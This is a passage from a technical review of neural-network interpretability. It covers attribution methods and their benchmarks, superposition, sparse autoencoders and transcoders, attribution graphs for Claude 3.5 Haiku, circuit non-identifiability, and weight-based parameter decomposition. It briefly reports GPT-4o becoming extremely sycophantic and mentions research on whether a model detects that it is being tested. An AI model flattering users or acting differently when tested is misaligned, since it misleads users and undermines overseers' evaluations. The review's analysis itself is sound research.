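| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

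Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between models with such similar components. The test also assumes that a model uses the subject to pick the verb, but it might partly rely on other words.

A different benchmark favours CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that CP-LRP agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing each token from film reviews that BERT was classifying. The paper suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule and its equal split may be responsible. The result of the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP assigns 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first.

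However, removal is not a neutral standard. Removing any one of those three numbers changes the output by 24, so the effects add up to 72. In the saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the effects of removing each input separately add up to zero.

*HiLRP* (2026) measured how much relevance each softmax treatment keeps in image transformers. AttnLRP's rule kept 0.29 of the total and CP-LRP's kept 0.82. But on one of the models, AttnLRP's rule better located the object in the picture. AttnLRP's scores may therefore be useful for finding which inputs matter, but they are poor at dividing the output among those inputs.

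*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should also assign relevance to information about each token's position, which earlier versions leave out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that software records when a network runs, so it doesn't depend on rules for particular types of layer.

### What the methods read

The methods use different values from inside the network:

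| Method | Internal values | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights, and the slope of each unit at the input | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | The same values at many points between baseline and input | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| DeepLIFT | Weights, and activations for both baseline and input | Forward passes for both, one backward pass |
| LRP | Weights and all activations at the input | One forward and one backward pass |
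| CP-LRP | The same, including attention weights and values | One forward and one backward pass |
| AttnLRP | The same as CP-LRP, plus queries and keys | One forward and one backward pass |

None of these methods changes the trained weights, and *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* lists saliency maps among the methods that need full read access but no permission to modify the model. Integrated gradients needs only the gradients, which standard software calculates. LRP requires more control over the code. Arras and colleagues implement it by rewriting a few operations so that the outputs stay the same but gradient × input gives the relevance. For AttnLRP, this implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

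### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps meet the minimum requirement that an explanation should change when random numbers replace the model's weights. They randomised the whole network at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer, and then single layers with the rest intact. They also compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

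*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two methods that failed the tests, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. For integrated gradients on an image network, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

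Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, which is also true of a map full of noise. Failing may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When a picture contains a single object, a map that outlines it may look much the same whatever the network has learned. The paper therefore used pictures that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, though they don't reliably show this on ordinary pictures.

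### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Removing important inputs should make a network less accurate, but accuracy could also drop because pictures with missing pixels look unlike the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test to separate these causes. ROAR ranks the pixels of every picture by attribution, replaces the top-ranked ones with a constant, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. It repeats the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels held little information that the remaining pixels lacked.

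Some methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT), accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies its axioms. Grad-CAM, which produces the coarse maps mentioned above, did much better.

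These results are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they look. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, and the ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. When a method selects scattered pixels, ROAR leaves their neighbours in place, but when a map is smooth, it removes whole patches. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. There were signs of this bias in the 2021 study, where smoothing the maps from the study's own method was enough to bring that method's score level with Grad-CAM's. Because ROAR involves retraining, it also tests a new network, which may use pixels that the original did not.

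### An impossibility theorem

Someone who was refused a loan may want to know whether slightly less debt would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and Shapley values can be useless for such questions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, where "linear" means that if the variables don't interact, each variable's attribution depends only on its own part of the model.

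Suppose that debt doesn't interact with income, and the baseline debt is 10 thousand. In one model, the score falls by 6 points for each extra thousand of debt. In another, it falls by 16 points between 10 and 11 thousand and rises by 4 between 11 and 12. For an applicant who owes 12 thousand, debt gets an attribution of −12 in both models, because under a complete and linear method the attribution depends only on the difference between the scores at 10 and 12 thousand. But owing slightly less would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

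Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any pair of behaviours near the applicant. Someone who sees only the attribution must decide which of the two behaviours the model has. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of deciding correctly when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which is no better than a coin toss. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the applicant and bends the model further away until the attribution has any desired value. This requires a baseline that extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to bend. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't.

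The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they asked whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. They changed each variable by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was close to random, so those results don't show a weakness specific to integrated gradients.

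A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the method was never meant to answer this question. In both of the lender's models, debt lowered the score by 12 points relative to the baseline, so an applicant who asks why they scored below average gets a correct answer. This defence works only if the reader knows which question the attribution answers. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for very small changes.

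Sarpong and Commey read the theorem more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that methods must therefore disagree. The theorem doesn't prove this, since integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity. But methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

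*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When input variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. For example, the lender might have one well-fitting model that relies mainly on income and another that relies mainly on debt. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one model or leave the two variables tied.

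Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing how a change to the input would affect the output by making the change and querying the model. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a model responds to any of ten pixels where a watermark might appear, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

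## What do neurons and internal features reveal about a language model's output?

Attribution methods can show which words in a sentence influenced a language model's next word, but not the steps in between. To describe those steps, researchers need internal parts with recognisable meanings. Single neurons, also called hidden units, are the obvious candidates, but in large language models few have one clear meaning, and many respond to several unrelated things.

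### Three concepts in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain this by superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to keep track of legal language, French and computer code. The two activations together define a point on a plane, so the network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

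| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron has a clear meaning. Neuron 1 has the same activation for French as for code, and neuron 2 responds to both in opposite directions. A later layer can still detect a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's row, adding the products and applying a ReLU. For a French poem, the sums are −0.5 for legal language, 1 for French and −0.5 for code. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, leaving only the 1 for French.

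For a French contract, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and legal language are both 0.5, half the correct value. If all three concepts occur together, their directions cancel out and the network represents none of them. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training small networks to compress five concepts of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

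Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active concept produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias can remove the false readings, but it also weakens the true one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also describes this drawback. Larger layers have room for far more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. These experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results apply to real networks.

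### Recovering the concepts

If concepts are directions, researchers can look for the directions instead of labelling neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active internal features. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies one to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, uses a version that amounts to

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

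The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of data and record the activations $x$ at one layer.
2. Subtract an adjustable offset $b$ and multiply by the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives a score for each internal feature, and there are more features than neurons.
3. Keep the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which adds up the features' directions in proportion to their scores. The result, $\hat{x}$, is an approximate copy of the activations.
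5. Adjust the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.
6. After training, look at the inputs on which each feature is most active and give it a label.

In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn the three rows of the table as its features, without anyone listing the concepts in advance. With $k = 1$, it would turn the activations for the French poem, −0.5 and 0.87, into a single score of 1 for French.

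A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained transcoders for a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One of the models they used was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

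Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats a step. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Merging could misrepresent the original model, which may really perform the repeated steps.

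### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph traces one output through these features. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalising divisor constant, as CP-LRP does. The total input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, and feature $s$ contributes to feature $t$

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection for that prompt. The graph also contains the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them and explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

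Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contains these steps:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate features that promote the word "Austin".
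- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, which is a shortcut.

So the model seems to work out the state on the way to the answer, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. But the graph describes the replacement model built from transcoder features, and the original model might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in the original model, inhibiting groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activations. In one test they also activated "California" features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland.

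| Intervention | Effect on other features | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | | Sacramento |

The California test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method fixes the activations in earlier layers at their altered values, so some of the predicted effects are bound to occur. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

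They also found steps that nobody could have inferred from the output. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the second line with "habit" instead. They found such planned words in about half the poems they studied.

These are successes from a larger set of attempts. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

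### What the features leave out

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. The error for a smaller, 18-layer model was about 11.5 percent, but errors build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the smaller model's feed-forward layers with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about 50 percent of cases. They left out the easiest cases, in which the original model was more than 80 percent confident.

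Error nodes make a graph add up, but nobody can interpret them. In one test, the model refused a prompt that asked for malware in words with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

Holding attention constant also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. For example, asked when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that information about the letter B came from the correct option, but not how the model recognised that option as correct.

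A larger dictionary (set of features) reduces the reconstruction error but can make the features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the dictionary grew. A broad feature can also stop responding to cases that a narrower feature covers, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Grouping features by hand helps, but it makes the explanation depend partly on the researcher's judgement.

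The labels can be wrong too. Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check them, because they can run the model on every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some features because they had looked only at examples of text. One feature that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

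A feature can be easy to label even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores of feature interpretability don't separate trained models from random ones. One possible reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. The California test is better evidence of learning, because a random network contains no knowledge of state capitals to redirect.

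Features have also done poorly on practical tasks. Researchers usually compare them with linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained on labelled examples to detect one thing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both methods on detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

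In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for other uses, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough competing method. Most of this evidence concerns tasks where researchers already know what they want to detect, so it counts less against using features to discover something that nobody has thought to label.

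### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a complete and accurate set of internal parts, we may not be able to tell which explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, a subset of its units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

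They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total. One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on" and an OR gate if 1 also counts.

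Starting from the algorithm instead didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looked for units that could hold each intermediate result. They tested each match by changing the units' activations and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different matches.

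As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Some of these conflicts may be less serious than they appear from the totals. The full network may not rely on a circuit that works alone, so a stricter test could rule some circuits out. The AND and OR interpretations of the adding unit both simplify the same sum, and they conflict only because the study limited interpretations to logic gates. But neither point explains why two algorithms passed the intervention test. Nobody can search a language model this way, so it is unknown how many other explanations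 would fit the Dallas example.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. That may be true even if today's tests can't single one out. Méloux and colleagues also consider a practical view, on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change that behaviour. The Dallas explanation does fairly well by that standard, which is lower than faithfulness.

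### Is it worth continuing?

These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can understand. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more of this research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field had produced almost no useful results despite more than a decade of effort.

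Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise. They prefer representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. This method also needs access to the model's internals.

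The argument about size is a strong objection to explaining a whole model but a weaker one to attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the graph failed on one such case, the scrambled request for malware.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers that networks should be easier to understand than the organisms biologists study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Those properties make experiments easier, but they don't make the explanation shorter. His examples of practical benefits are more persuasive. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated sequence, led to better designs for a rival type of language model.

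Potts concedes that he has no comparable success to report in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part.

By December 2025, researchers inside the field were divided too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team was disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks concrete safety problems and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach by citing Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model can detect that it is being tested. In that research, adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

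Leo Gao, of OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and their explanation left out the feed-forward layers. Gao's team can now explain roughly similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models with few connections to do this, so the results don't show that existing models have such simple circuits.

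Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers have to use weaker tests to make progress. One reply to the post doubts that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer.

The evidence favours Google DeepMind's approach for detecting a known problem, since probes take little compute and have worked at least as well. The case for internal features is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, but they can't yet provide much reassurance. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

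Researchers have also not settled whether activations are the best place to look for a model's parts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) decomposes the weights instead. On models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, its circuits had fewer connections than transcoder circuits with the same fidelity.

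## Can a language model's weights be split into understandable parts?

Activations are what a network's weights produce on particular inputs, so internal features describe the results of a computation better than the computation itself. Suppose a layer multiplies two activations by the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the two activations are equal in all the text a researcher has recorded. For (1, 1), the output is (4, 4). But the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (4, 0) gives the same output as $W$ whenever the activations are equal, so the recordings can't show which matrix the layer contains. The difference appears only on new text. For (1, −1), $W$ gives (2, −2) and the other matrix gives (4, 4).

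Transcoders have this weakness because they learn a substitute for a layer from its behaviour on sample text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that the substitute has a different mathematical form from the original layer, which makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of text or to work out which weights to edit. They therefore decompose the weights themselves, an approach called parameter decomposition.

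### Rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers $u$ multiplied by a row of numbers $v^\top$. Given activations $x$, it computes the number $v \cdot x$ and outputs that number times $u$. Researchers call $v$ the read direction and $u$ the write direction.

One way to split the matrix above is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

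The piece full of 2s has the read direction (1, 1), and the other piece has (1, −1). For the activations (1, 1), the other piece computes 1 − 1 = 0, so the piece full of 2s produces the whole output of (4, 4). For the activations (1, −1), the piece full of 2s outputs zero, and the other piece produces the whole output.

The matrix can also be split into its columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

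Now (1, 1) and (1, −1) both need both pieces. The earlier split is simpler if those activations are the usual ones, but splitting by columns is simpler if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are more common, so the best split depends on the data. The pieces of any split must add up to $W$, which rules out the false matrix with rows (4, 0) and (4, 0). Bushnaq and colleagues also allow more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, because superposition lets a layer handle more concepts than it has neurons.

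A split must do more than add up correctly and use few pieces per input. Suppose it also contained two pieces that cancel out, one with a 5 in the top left corner and one with a −5 there. Removing both leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged, but removing only the piece with the −5 changes the output to (9, 4). A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would not detect this change.

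Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone invents a separate piece for every training text. Each piece produces the right output for its own text, and one more piece makes the sum correct. This decomposition passes the simple test, but as a lookup table it explains nothing about the model. The method therefore requires that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

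### The five terms of the training objective

Training adjusts the read and write directions of every piece. It also trains a second network that takes the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The importance limits how far a test may turn the piece down. Its strength during the test is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1. If $g = 1$, the piece stays at full strength, and if $g = 0$, it can have any strength from zero to full. The model's output should barely change. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart.

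The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms, and training tries to make it small:

1. **Random removal.** The KL divergence when the values of $r$ are random.
2. **Adversarial removal.** The KL divergence when an optimiser has searched for the values of $r$ that do the most damage.
3. **Number of pieces.** The sum of $g^p$ over all pieces. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the important pieces.
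4. **Frequency of use.** A penalty of about $s \log_2(1+s)$ for a piece that is important $s$ times. One rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes, and this term favours splitting it. A piece with 8 uses costs 25.4, while two pieces with 4 uses each cost 18.6 in total.
5. **Leftover.** The squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its pieces. Whatever difference remains counts as an extra piece with an importance of zero, so the tests can remove it too.

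Random removal is not enough because it samples only a tiny share of the possible combinations and can miss harmful ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial term, an optimiser could find removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

An unrestricted optimiser would be too strict a test, though. Each unused piece adds a little noise to the output, and most of this noise cancels out. An optimiser could produce a large error even in a good decomposition by removing only the pieces whose noise is negative. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it has to exploit systematic faults to produce a large error. They do not know how much robustness a decomposition needs.

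### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. About 28 million of the parameters are outside the embedding table, which turns tokens into activations and back. They split the 24 matrices containing those 28 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of the pieces were used in the end, and on average 205 were important at each position in a text.

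They measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) for the token that actually comes next.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All pieces at full strength, no leftover | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Mainly or only the important pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7 to 4.9 percent. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 percent of its training, so the important pieces leave out much of what the model learned after that.

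The decomposition does much worse when an optimiser chooses the removals:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces does more damage than replacing the model with uniform guessing. Some of this damage may be the harmless noise described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust.

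Many of the pieces are easy to label. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The method also splits up attention, which the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku held constant. A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and researchers usually study them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that together direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing their joint contribution eliminated that attention in all of those heads.

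The comparison with transcoders is less clear. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers, their pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But they had trained the pieces to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When both methods had the same objective, this advantage disappeared. The pieces still did better on tests that differed from their training objective. They also didn't become narrower when more were available. As the number available varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder features grew with dictionary size.

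Two further results make it harder to regard the pieces as the model's true parts. First, repeating the decomposition from a different random start gives noticeably different pieces. The best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Second, the network that scores importance has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The removal tests check its scores, but nobody has explained how it computes them.

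### How the model predicts "her"

Given the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when an optimiser removes the others, and were left with 150. They traced the two strongest routes to the output:

- At "princess", pieces in the first feed-forward layer respond to female names and words about women, as well as to some unrelated text. Attention in the last layer carries this information to the next position. Removing the piece that outputs it there changes the top prediction to "his".
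- At "lost", other pieces respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the search without the optimiser, only six pieces were left, almost all of them from these two routes. These six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, but the probability falls below 0.0005 if an optimiser chooses the strengths of the other pieces. The six are an incomplete explanation because they promote "her" but don't suppress the routes to other words. The researchers think much of the earlier research on circuits has the same flaw, because it tested only one way of removing the rest of the network.

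The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar set of 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the set for "princess". The prince set also had a six-piece version. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

The larger explanation is also incomplete. Even with all 150 pieces kept, an optimiser can lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. The researchers did not try to explain most of the 150 pieces. Their graph shows how strongly one piece influences another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

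### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece has a known function, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is important when the model processes the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and its behaviour on other colons was largely unaffected.

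They compared this edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the edit in the text around emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both. The researchers chose this task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder. The edit is good evidence that they understood this piece, but it doesn't show that editing by hand is better than ordinary training.

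### Cheaper decompositions

Splitting every matrix is expensive, and two variants from July and September 2026 reduce the cost in different ways.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, split only the weights that matter for chosen inputs into pieces and leave the rest of each matrix as one large leftover. On the chosen inputs, the pieces must reproduce the model's output however much of the leftover an optimiser removes. The method also uses ordinary text, with the leftover fully on, to prevent the pieces from having arbitrary effects there.

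They used this variant to extract the parts of the same four-layer model that handle CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only those pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tested.

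A stricter test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Python programmers usually import the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 pieces involved in these completions. They took two pairs, each with one numpy piece and one pandas piece, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions for most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the pieces for swapping, so this is stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction.

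However, short memorised phrases are an easy case. A model may also have several mechanisms for the same task, and if a few of them can reproduce the behaviour, the decomposition may leave the others in the unexplained remainder.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines a decomposition of a model's weights with a decomposition of its activations. Each piece of a weight matrix has a matching internal feature and is on only when that feature is active. Training compares the pieces' output with the original matrix's output, so it doesn't have to work through all the later layers. This makes the method practical for larger models, although most tests covered a single matrix per model.

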